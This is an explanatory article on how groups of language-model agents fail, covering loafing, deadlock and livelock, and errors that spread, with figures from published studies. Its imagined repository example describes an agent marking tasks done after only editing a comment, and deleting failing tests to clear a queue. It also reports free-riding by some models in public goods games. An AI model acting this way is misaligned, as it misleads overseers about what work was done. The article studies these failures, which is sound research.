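# How groups of language-model agents fail: idle members, stalled work and faults that spread from one agent

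## Groups of language-model agents and the three ways they fail

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The program gives the model some text, carries out the action specified in the model's reply (running a command, editing a file, sending a message), adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. It repeats this loop until the task is done or someone stops it. Companies and researchers now often put several agents on one job, hoping they will get more done than a single agent would. The agents divide the work, edit the same files and send each other messages.

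A group of language-model agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't. Two agents can each wait for the other. An agent can leave work undone while four others seem to be busy with it. One agent can make a false statement that the whole group later takes for granted. Each member may be good at the task when working alone, so tests of one agent at a time easily miss these problems.

### What an agent has in view

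Engineers call the software around the model its scaffolding. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes scaffolding as turning the model's output into actions, feeding observations back, connecting the model to outside tools and usually supplying memory. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so apart from what it learned in training, it can use only the text in the current call. That text is the agent's context, and its maximum length is the context window.

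The AI Village, for example, is a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and pursue common goals. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* lists what an agent's context holds when a session begins: who the agent is, what the Village is, which tools it has, the current goal, the recent chat, the agent's memory file and a limited history of its work on its computer. The agent then takes one action at a time. After 40 actions it decides what to add to the memory file, and when that file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. The agent therefore knows its earlier work mainly through notes it wrote itself and may have summarised several times. Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop doubts, so the file may record that the agent checked a document but not how thoroughly.

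Other agents' words come in by the same route. The recent chat is largely their output, a file that the agent opens may be their work too, and the memory file holds the agent's earlier interpretation of both. Agents affect each other almost entirely in this way. One agent writes something, the scaffolding places it in another agent's context, and the second agent's next output depends on it and then enters the context of a third. The scaffolding can label each passage with its author, but a label doesn't show whether the author had checked the claim. Reid and colleagues go further and argue that an agent typically accepts a peer's flawed output as a valid premise where a human colleague might have questioned it. How often that happens has to be measured, but it can happen whenever one agent reads another's output.

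### Who reads whom

The pattern of who reads whose output is the group's topology. Three simple patterns come up again and again.

- In a **chain**, each agent reads only the output of the one before it, e.g. one agent writes a specification, the next writes the code and the last one tests it.
- In a **star**, all communication goes through one agent at the hub.
- In a **mesh**, every agent reads every other.

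Five agents need four links in a chain or a star and ten in a mesh. A mesh of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ links, so twenty agents have 190. The pattern of links also determines where information can get lost or stopped. If the second agent in a chain drops a fact, no later agent can recover it from the messages. The hub of a star can check everything that passes through it, but it may not do so. In a mesh, mistakes and corrections both reach every agent in one step.

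The hub of a star is usually an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that splits the job into parts, assigns them to the other agents and assembles the results. The other agents generally don't see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so they have little chance of noticing if the orchestrator divides it badly. It also matters whether the orchestrator has real control over the other agents. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by agents in 2025 and told one of them, Kyle, that it was the chief executive. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, that title existed only in Kyle's instructions. The software gave Kyle no control over the other agents, and they weren't set up to follow it, so the company didn't operate as a star despite Kyle's title.

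*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains the trade-offs of using an orchestrator through the theory of distributed systems, in which many computers work on one problem. A team with an orchestrator needs fewer messages, and the orchestrator can make sure that only one agent at a time changes a shared file. But if assignments are fixed, one slow agent can hold up all the others. Agents that choose their own tasks can work around a slow agent, but they send more messages and collide more often.

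Agents affect each other through shared files and shared memory as well as messages. Shared memory is any store of notes that outlasts a single session and that several agents load into their contexts. A message typically drops out of view as newer ones arrive, but a line in shared memory is loaded again at the start of every session until someone deletes it. Shared files can also change the intended topology. If the agents around a hub all read and write one notes file, each agent reads what all the others write, so the group is a mesh even if its messages all go through the hub.

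### Five agents and one repository

Groups of this kind have gone furthest in software, and two published accounts describe how they work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes sixteen agents that ran Anthropic's models and had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. Each agent started in a fresh environment with no context, so the instructions told agents to keep progress files up to date for later agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, also began with agents of equal status, which used locks to claim tasks in a shared file. Cursor later split the agents into planners, which create tasks,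 and workers, which carry them out.

A smaller and imaginary version is enough to show the failures. Five agents, A to E, have to repair a code repository (a program's source files together with the history of changes to them) in which forty tests fail. They share four things:

- a task queue, which lists the failing tests and from which an agent claims one at a time;
- file locks: before editing a file an agent puts its name on the lock, and the others have to wait until it takes the name off;
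- a message channel that all five read;
- a notes file that every agent reads when it starts a session and to which any agent may add.

Suppose also that any of the five, working alone and with enough time, could fix any of the forty tests.

Agent E spends the afternoon claiming tasks, opening a few files, posting that it agrees with B's approach, and marking each task as done after correcting a comment. E repairs nothing, but the channel looks busy and the queue gets shorter.

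In another case, agent A has locked `parser.py` and finds that its repair also requires a change to `schema.py`, which agent B has locked. B, in turn, needs `parser.py`. Both follow the rule that an agent keeps its lock until its change is complete, so neither can ever finish.

A, B and C might instead keep revising the same function. A makes it return an empty value when there is no input, because A's test requires that. B's test requires an error message, so B puts the error back. C rewrites the function to try to satisfy both tests, and breaks something that A needs. They take turns with the lock as they should, but the number of failing tests stays the same as they make more changes.

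Or D misreads a log and writes in the notes file that the time-zone test is faulty and its failures don't matter. C reads the note and skips the test. B copies the note into its summary. When A asks in the channel whether the time-zone failure is real, three agents reply that it isn't, but all three replies are based on D's note, which nobody checked.

These four stories belong to three families. In the first, **members contribute too little**. E does hardly any work, but this family also includes an agent that only repeats its peers' answer, since it adds a vote but no evidence. In the second, **the group stops making progress**, either because agents wait for each other (deadlock) or because they keep acting without advancing the task (livelock). In the third, **a fault spreads from one member**. The fault may be a false claim, like D's note, or a harmful behavior, as it would have been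 if D had written that the quickest way to clear the queue is to delete the failing tests and the others had started deleting them. Published taxonomies classify failures differently, and often more finely, but these three families have different mechanisms, so different measures might prevent them.

### Process loss

To call any of this a failure of the group, one needs an idea of what the group could have done. Research on human teams has had one since 1972, when the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed an equation that Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, recalls from his student days:

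$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process losses}$$

Potential productivity is what a team could in theory achieve with its members' resources. Process losses are the part of that potential lost in working together, and Steiner's main examples were problems of coordination and motivation. Stalled work is clearly a coordination loss, and an idle member resembles a motivation loss, at least in its effects. A spreading error fits less neatly, because agents can work hard and coordinate flawlessly while relying on a false premise.

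Potential productivity is the hard term to pin down. Say that one agent fixes four tests an hour. Five agents might then seem capable of twenty, but only if no repair has to wait for another. Amdahl's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues borrow from computing, gives the ceiling. If a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel, then $s$ workers can speed it up by at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

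If half the work can be done in parallel, five agents give a speedup of about 1.67, or just under seven tests an hour. A group that fixes six has lost very little to its own process, even though six looks poor next to twenty.

For groups that discuss a question and answer it, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, use a definition that needs no theory of the potential. Every member answers alone first. Write $s_i^{(0)}$ for the score of member $i$ at that point and $s_G^{(T)}$ for the members' average score after the discussion. Process loss has occurred if

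$$s_G^{(T)} < \max_i s_i^{(0)},$$

i.e. if the group ends up below its best member's starting point. The opposite is an assembly bonus, and Tak and colleagues distinguish a strong one (the group ends above its best member) from a weak one (it ends above its members' initial average). A group can show a weak bonus and a process loss at once. If five agents start at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 0.6. If all of them finish at 0.75, the discussion has helped the typical member, and yet the user would have done better to take the best agent's answer and skip the discussion (assuming that the user could tell which agent was best).

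This standard works only where each member can attempt the whole task alone. It is also lenient, because members who know different things might together have done much better than the best of them. For the repository, a more natural comparison is what Hackman calls a nominal group, in which the same members work separately without meeting and someone combines their results.

### Safety and liveness

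Process loss measures how much a group lost, while two concepts from computing sort failures by their form. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of properties to prove about programs that run side by side. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. ("Safety" is a technical term here and has no special connection with the dangers of AI.) In the repository, "two agents never edit the same file at the same time" is a safety property, and "every task in the queue eventually gets done" is a liveness property.

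Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. Treat a run of the system as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, in which a run that stops repeats its last state forever, and treat a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. Let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

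In words: if a run violates $P$, then there is a definite moment after which no continuation $\beta$ can put things right. And $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement on a run can be expressed as a combination of the two.

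The two demands can conflict. A group that never edits a file satisfies the safety property "no two agents edit the same file at once". File locks protect this property, but they also make it possible for A and B to wait for each other forever.

Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, because a deadlock is a definite bad event that happens at a definite time. But a deadlocked group also never empties its queue, so it violates liveness too. Livelock violates only liveness. However long A, B and C have been overwriting each other, their next edit might satisfy all the tests. Nobody can therefore prove a livelock from a finite log, and whoever monitors the group has to choose a deadline. "All tests pass within two hours" is a safety property, because any violation is definite once the two hours are up. In practice some deadline always exists, because every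 run costs money. Ratliff's agents, left alone after a meeting, went on planning a company outing until they had used up his $30 of prepaid credit.

D's false note causes a different kind of failure. The queue empties and the agents stop without stalling, but the time-zone bug is still in the program. This violates the safety property that computer scientists call partial correctness, which requires that if a program stops, its output is right. E's idleness may violate neither kind of property if another agent notices the unrepaired tests and fixes them. The group then finishes with correct code, but later and with more effort, and only a measure of process loss would show the difference.

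Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with computing has limits. Agents communicate in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and their errors are often errors of meaning, whereas the classical theory mostly assumes machines that fail in well-defined ways. An agent may also ignore a lock, which would end a deadlock but break the rule the lock was meant to enforce.

### Faults without a faulty member

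When A and B wait for each other, the fault lies in the combination of the rule they both follow, the locks and the order in which they happened to start. Reid and colleagues state the general point: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The rule here is sensible, and either agent would finish its repair if the other were removed. Testing either agent alone would never show the problem, because an agent alone never meets a lock that another agent holds.

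In Carlini's project, the agents worked well in parallel as long as there were many separate failing tests. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous task, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them moving again by changing the test harness so that different agents met different bugs in different files. The agents could then fix the bugs, which suggests that the obstacle was how the work was distributed among them. This is one engineer's account of one project, without a controlled comparison.

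Kozobarich expects better models to remove some of the trouble, such as fabrication and clumsy use of tools, but argues that better agents won't automatically work better as a group. That seems right for deadlock, where programming skill doesn't matter. It is less obvious for idle members and spreading errors, since a more careful agent might have done E's work properly or checked D's note before relying on it.

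The false note also differs from the deadlock in that one agent, D, made the mistake, and anyone who reads back through the notes file can find the line. C, B and A had a part in the outcome too, but they used the file in the normal way, and there would be little point in keeping it if each of them had to verify every line before acting on it. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the agent and the step that caused a group's failure. That search has a fairly clear answer in D's case, but there may be no single agent to find in the case of the two locks.

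## How often groups fail, and what counts as a failure of the group

Failure attribution starts from a run that has already failed, so it can't show how common failures are or whether one agent working alone would also have failed. Most published percentages come from researchers who read run logs and labelled what went wrong. Far fewer studies have given the same tasks to a single agent, and only those can show that working as a group caused the failure.

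### Fourteen failure modes

The best-known collection of labelled logs comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It contains more than 1,600 traces (complete logs of what the agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks, which are ready-made programs for running several agents together. A run counted as a failure if the group didn't achieve the task's goal. Expert annotators read 150 of the traces, named the faults they found instead of working from a fixed list, and merged the names into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

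Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, to see whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it describes people reading 15 traces. A language model labelled most of the full collection, and such labels are less stable. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, had several models judge the same failures under the same definitions, and they sometimes disagreed about the specific cause. (Those judges saw only the group's final response and the correct answer, so they had less to go on than a model that reads the trace.)

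MAST sorts its 14 modes into three categories:

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Resetting the conversation | 2.2% |
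| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all failure labels, and one run can carry several labels. Repeated steps therefore account for 15.7% of labels, not necessarily 15.7% of runs. Some later papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quote category shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from an earlier edition with about 200 traces.

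A share of labels also leaves open whether a mode does any harm, because the same thing may happen in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on newer models and compared the two outcomes. Incorrect verification separated them best. With Gemini-3-Flash it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, with Kimi-K2 in 83% and 43%, and with GPT-OSS-120B in 94% and 50%. So half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs contained a faulty check and came out right anyway. (The paper also prints a breakdown by mode, supposedly of its own runs, which matches the MAST shares digit for digit. It probably comes from MAST and shouldn't count as a replication.)

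### Idle members, livelock and spread in MAST

Livelock is the failure that MAST covers best. Repeated steps and not knowing when to stop together make up 28.1% of the labels. But a single agent can also repeat itself, and neither label requires agents to undo each other's work, as A, B and C did in the repository. MAST has no mode for deadlock.

It also has no category for loafing. An annotator who noticed agent E, which marked tasks as done after correcting a comment, might choose "disobeying the role specification" or "incorrect verification", but neither would show that E left the work to others. The closest categories are withheld information and ignored input, which together make up only 2.7% of the labels. Both may well be undercounted. An annotator can see a repeated step in the log, but to notice withheld information, they have to work out what an agent knew and didn't mention.

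MAST has labels for missing and incorrect verification, but none for the spread of an error between agents. An annotator could label D's false note about the time-zone test as incorrect verification. The agents that believed the note might get a label for missing verification, but the labels wouldn't connect their mistakes to D's. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, a pipeline ended with a confident estimate because the later agents hadn't checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, which fitted the verification category well. In another, criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view, which fitted the category "misalignment between agents" but no specific mode. In a third, the agents all settled near the midpoint of their estimates,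 and the closest mode was a poor match.

MAST also reflects the groups it came from, whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate taxonomy for agents that each keep a private context and may work for different people. It argues that MAST's definitions of repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets assume a shared process. It also adds failures that MAST lacks, such as when nobody discovers what an agent can do.

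### Counts from debates that went wrong

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens between agents. In most runs, three, five or seven agents first answered a question separately. Then, for at most five rounds, they read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers. The questions came from eight existing test sets covering medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects.

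Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 (49%) ended with a wrong answer. This failure rate applies only to the questions, models and rules tested. On two of the test sets, giving agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while raising the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

The taxonomy covers the 3,211 wrong runs that lasted more than one round. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the labelling, and a run could receive several labels. Premature consensus, where the agents agree before properly examining the evidence, appeared in 1,913 runs (60%). Oscillating answers, where the group's preferred answer keeps changing, appeared in 834 (26%). To test the labels, Pitre and colleagues asked annotators who had not yet seen the taxonomy to describe what had gone wrong in 200 of the runs. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the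 taxonomy's specific labels.

Some of the large percentages are less informative than they look. "Recovery or correction failure" applies to 94.9% of these runs, but a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it.

The counts for premature consensus and oscillation aren't failure rates, because Pitre and colleagues selected the runs for having failed. Write $C$ for premature consensus and $F$ for a wrong final answer. The count gives $P(C \mid F)$, the share of wrong runs with premature consensus. Someone who is watching a group agree quickly would rather know $P(F \mid C)$, the chance that it will now get the answer wrong. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

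$$P(F \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(C \mid F)\,P(F) + P(C \mid \text{not } F)\,(1 - P(F))}.$$

How likely a group is to be wrong when it agrees prematurely depends on how often groups fail overall and how often both failed and successful groups agree prematurely. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates and found premature consensus in 20% of them, compared with 71% of failed debates on the same six test sets. Oscillation appeared in 14.4% of successful debates and 28.7% of failed ones. With these rates of premature consensus, a group that agrees prematurely is wrong 78% of the time if half of all debates fail, but 28% of the time if one in ten fails.

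Even the contrast between 71% and 20% is unreliable, because the model that labelled the failed debates had a prompt that presupposed failure, while the prompt for the successful ones hid the outcome. A labeller told that the answer was wrong can easily classify the agreement before it as premature. Pitre and colleagues also labelled a smaller set of 304 debates, which paired a right and a wrong debate on the same question, with the outcome hidden from the labeller. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split nearly evenly between right and wrong debates.

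There are at least two explanations. Knowing the outcome may have inflated the earlier difference. Alternatively, hard questions may cause both early agreement and wrong answers, in which case pairing debates by question would remove the difference. (The definition was also somewhat stricter in the smaller set.) In either case, the 1,913 runs are poor evidence that early agreement caused the failures.

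One label in the taxonomy, "low-signal contribution", is close to loafing. It appeared in 14.7% of failed runs with seven agents and 4.4% of the others. But Pitre and colleagues note that their debates don't represent groups that work through files, tools and shared memory. The debates didn't use locks or task queues, so these counts don't measure how often agents block each other.

### One agent with the same budget

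When five agents fail to repair a repository, running the same task with a single agent can show whether the group is at fault. The single agent gets the same tools and the same total number of tokens, which are the word fragments that a model reads and writes and which determine most of the cost. If it succeeds, the failure can be attributed to the group. Otherwise, the model may be too weak or the tests impossible to pass.

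Let $S_1(B)$ be the average score of one agent with a budget of $B$ tokens, and $S_G(B)$ that of a group whose members share the same $B$. The relative gain from using a group is

$$\Delta = \frac{S_G(B) - S_1(B)}{S_1(B)}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ over many runs counts as a failure of the group as a way of organising the work. One run isn't enough to establish this, because an agent that usually succeeds may fail by bad luck.

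Equal token budgets matter because extra tokens often improve results by themselves. If each of five agents gets as many tokens as the single agent, the group has five times the budget and may do better even if its members hinder each other. The single agent could use the extra tokens to check its work, or to answer the question several times and take the most common answer, which is called majority voting. Smit and colleagues found in earlier experiments that debate between agents doesn't reliably beat majority voting.

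The comparison has weaknesses. It ignores elapsed time, though speed may be the reason for using a group, since five agents can finish in an hour what takes one agent an afternoon. It favours the single agent when the whole task fits into one context window and puts it at a disadvantage otherwise. It also doesn't show why a group fell short. A member may have sat idle, two members may have blocked each other, or each may have had too few tokens to understand its part.

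Comparing the real group with Hackman's nominal group, whose agents have no contact with each other, also helps with that last problem. The difference between their results shows how much contact helped or hurt.

### Gains and losses by type of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports the most extensive experiment of this kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line work. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and varied how the agents were connected while keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same.

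The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group. The "independent" design was a nominal group, whose agents had no contact with each other. In the "centralized" design, each agent communicated only with an orchestrator. In the "decentralized" design, agents messaged each other directly as peers. The "hybrid" design had an orchestrator but also let the other agents communicate directly.

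The results depended heavily on the task:

- In financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a centralized group scored 80.8% higher than a single agent.
- In web browsing, decentralized groups scored 9.2% higher.
- In game planning, where each step depends on the ones before it, every kind of group did worse, by between 39% and 70%.

These are relative changes, so if a single agent solves half of the planning tasks, a loss of 70% means the group solves 15% of them.

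The 70% loss occurred in the independent design, where agents never read each other's messages and so can't have misled each other or wasted tokens on discussion. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in planning to coordination overhead that breaks up the agents' reasoning under a fixed budget. The independent groups more likely did worse because each agent had only part of the budget and couldn't build on the others' work. A large loss under an equal budget can therefore occur without any of the three families of failure.

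Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent scored above about 45%. When a single agent does well, a group has less room to improve on it but still has the overhead of coordination. Groups also did worse on tasks with many tools, which the researchers attribute to each agent having fewer tokens left to use the tools.

The 45% figure is a pattern in a statistical model and shouldn't be treated as a fixed threshold. The model explained 37% of the variation in performance on data it hadn't been fitted to ($R^2 = 0.373$). It was better at ranking designs, and identified the best one for 87% of the task configurations held back for testing. So the experiment is better evidence about which kind of group suits a task than about how well that group will perform.

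### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The figures from this experiment that are easiest to misread are its "error amplification" factors, 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for centralized ones. They can look as if independent groups fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues do have a measure of that kind, the task-level factor:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{error rate of the group}}{\text{error rate of the single agent}}.$$

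But 17.2 and 4.4 are values of a different measure, the trace-level factor $A_e^{\text{trace}}$, which uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra computation results from coordination failures. A group could do a lot of extra work and still give the right answer.

The two can't be the same. No error rate exceeds 100%, so if a single agent fails 40% of the time, $A_{\text{task}}$ can be at most 2.5. A value of 17.2 would require a single agent that fails less than 6% of the time.

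*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives another limit. Say that $n$ agents work on separate parts of a task, each goes wrong with probability $p$ independently of the others, and one wrong part spoils the result. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{group fails})}{p} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n.$$

Under these assumptions, a ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. If a hub catches each error with probability $d$, the limit falls to $n(1-d)$. The two published factors measure extra work, not ratios of failure rates, so they can't be used in this formula to estimate $d$. Their ratio is about 3.9, which would imply that the hub catches roughly three quarters of all errors, but this figure should not be cited as a detection rate.

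The factor of 17.2 also doesn't measure how a false claim spreads between agents, because agents in the independent design don't read each other's output. One agent's mistake can reach the combined result, but no other agent can build on it. The comparison with 4.4 is still some evidence for a central check, though it doesn't show how many agents a false claim would reach without one.

### An audit of collective effects

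Even with equal budgets, an experiment can produce the very effect that it claims to discover. An instruction such as "you tend to follow the majority" is the plainest example. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, looked for problems of this sort in simulations of human society by language models. The September 2026 edition of their audit covers 576 studies from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements:

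- profile: the agents differ from each other;
- interaction: they respond to what others actually do, and not to a summary supplied by the researcher;
- memory: they keep and update what they have learned;
- minimal control: the instructions don't dictate the result;
- unawareness: the agents can't tell what the experiment is testing;
- realism: the researchers compare the results with data on real people if they make claims about people.

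In the audit, 91.1% broke at least one requirement. Six recent models worked out the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. They judged that 50.6% of the instructions steered the outcome, though they agreed only moderately with human judges on this (average kappa 0.49).

The audit's results look no better for the studies closest to work teams. Of the studies of collaboration and division of labour that gave enough information to judge, 27.8% met the requirement of minimal control. Among studies of conformity, 15.6% met the requirement of unawareness.

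Zhou and colleagues then repeated five experiments with the missing controls added:

| Experiment | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreading among agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friendships and enmities settling into balanced patterns | Hid the labels "friend" and "enemy", so that agents had to infer them from conversation | Balanced patterns fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
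| A message passed along a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message changed faster |
| Following the majority | Replaced a tally of votes with a discussion | Agents switched answers less often |
| Popular agents attracting more friends | Hid the number of friends and let agents talk | No detectable difference in how unevenly friendships were distributed |

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, cites this audit for the claim that most reported collective effects vanish or reverse under proper controls. That claim is stronger than the audit supports. Zhou and colleagues write "often", based on five experiments they chose partly because each broke the requirement of minimal control or unawareness. Three of the effects weakened, one didn't change, and in the message chain the high accuracy reported earlier turned out to depend on the instruction.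 The 91.1% is the share of studies with a design flaw, and such studies can still have correct results.

The message chain matters most for groups that work. The added control revealed more distortion there than the original experiment had found, so a badly designed study can also hide a group's failure.

Some of the requirements also matter less for work teams than for simulated societies. Testing whether five agents repair a repository doesn't require data on real people. A tally of votes may be an unrealistic way for a person to learn what others think, but an orchestrator could easily send one to an agent. If agents follow the tally, the team has a real problem, even if this shows nothing about human beings.

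### The age of the models

Most of these numbers come from models that are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o-generation models produced the MAST traces, and Kim and colleagues used models available by the end of 2025. Pitre and colleagues published in October 2026, but they ran their debates on open-weight models (models that anyone can download). These ranged from LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, and all are far behind the current leaders.

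Chen's experiments, which include the current models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, show that results can carry over poorly from one model to another. Chen sorted agents into two groups with arbitrary names, had them divide points between members of both for ten rounds, and then tested whom they favoured. The shared history increased GPT-5.6-Terra's favouritism toward its own group by 7.75 points out of 10. The newer GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history in which each group favoured its own members. A test of its ordinary behaviour would have missed this susceptibility.

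Better models could shift the comparison between groups and single agents in either direction. If the 45% regularity holds, groups will lose their advantage on today's tasks as single agents improve, but people will presumably then give groups harder tasks, on which a single agent again scores low. Kim and colleagues' ranking of designs held up on newer models that they hadn't used to fit it, so the ranking may stay accurate for longer than the percentages.

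### Checks for later experiments

An experiment on loafing, stalled work or spread would be much more convincing if it met the following checks.

- It includes a single agent with the same tools and total token budget, and also the same group without contact. Elapsed time is reported separately.
- The researchers label successful runs as well as failed ones, and whoever applies the labels doesn't know the outcome.
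- The instructions don't ask for the behavior under study, and the researchers check whether the models can guess the hypothesis.
- Conditions differ in one respect at a time. This can conflict with natural interaction, because live agents never produce quite the same conversation twice. Chen handled the conflict by using both live histories and scripted ones.
- The group is the unit of analysis. Five agents that read each other's messages don't supply five independent observations.
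- The result holds under several wordings and on several models, including current ones. Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that small changes in wording shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model, while the same change moved another model by 1 point.
- The choice costs the agent something. When Chen's agents divided points that they couldn't keep, a bare group label produced 6.2 points of favouritism in GPT-4.1-mini. Once they could keep points for themselves, the effect fell to 1.8. An experiment on loafing needs a cost of this kind too, since an agent that gains nothing by saving effort has no reason to leave the work to others.

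## Agents that do less than their share

In 1913 the French engineer Max Ringelmann published measurements of men hauling loads alone and together. Eight men pulling together exerted only about half the combined force they could exert separately. They may have lost coordination by pulling at slightly different moments, or each man may have pulled less hard because the others were pulling too. Psychologists call the second effect **social loafing**, in which a member puts in less effort because it is, or believes it is, working in a group.

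Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated the loss from reduced effort from the loss from poor coordination. They asked students to shout as loudly as they could, wearing blindfolds and headphones so that they couldn't tell who else was shouting. In some trials, a student believed that five others were shouting too but was actually alone. That student had no one to coordinate with, so any drop in loudness had to come from reduced effort. Students in these imaginary groups of six shouted at 74% of their solo level. In real groups of six, the output per person was 36% of the solo level. If effort fell equally in both, voices interfering with each other reduced the output by a further factor of $0.36/0.74 \approx 0.49$.

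Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies of people and found a moderate average loafing effect, about 0.44 standard deviations. Loafing was weaker when experimenters could identify each person's output and when people believed nobody else was duplicating their part.

The imaginary group would be easy to set up with agents. An experimenter can start the same model twice from the same files and change only the sentence about its colleagues. If $e$ is some measure of effort, then loafing is

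$$L = e(\text{believes it works alone}) - e(\text{believes it has colleagues}).$$

The agent needs to be assigned the same share of the work in both runs. Otherwise it may do less in the group only because it has less to do. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests models without live peers, but it mainly examines whether a model abandons its own reasoning and defers to its peers' consensus.

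### Free-riding, empty queues and duplicate work

A free-rider takes the benefit of the group's work without bearing its share of the cost, so free-riding needs a conflict between what is good for the member and what is good for the group. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied it with a public goods game. Each of $N$ players receives $e$ tokens and puts $c_i$ of them into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by $\alpha$ and splits it equally, so player $i$ ends the round with

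$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j.$$

The experiment used seven agents with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of $\alpha = 1.6$. If all seven share one pool, an agent gets back only $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ tokens for each token it contributes. When everyone contributes everything, each agent ends up with 32 tokens. If one agent keeps its 20 while the others contribute everything, it ends up with about 47 and the others with about 27 each.

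Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, an agent chose between a pool whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a pool without this option. Contributing 5 tokens or fewer counted as free-riding. OpenAI's o1-mini did this in 69% of its choices and o1-preview in 51%, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B never did. The first two are reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never free-rode at its medium setting but did so in 30% of choices at its high setting. All of these models are now old. The instructions also gave the agents no goal, whereas agents in a work team are usually told to help the group.

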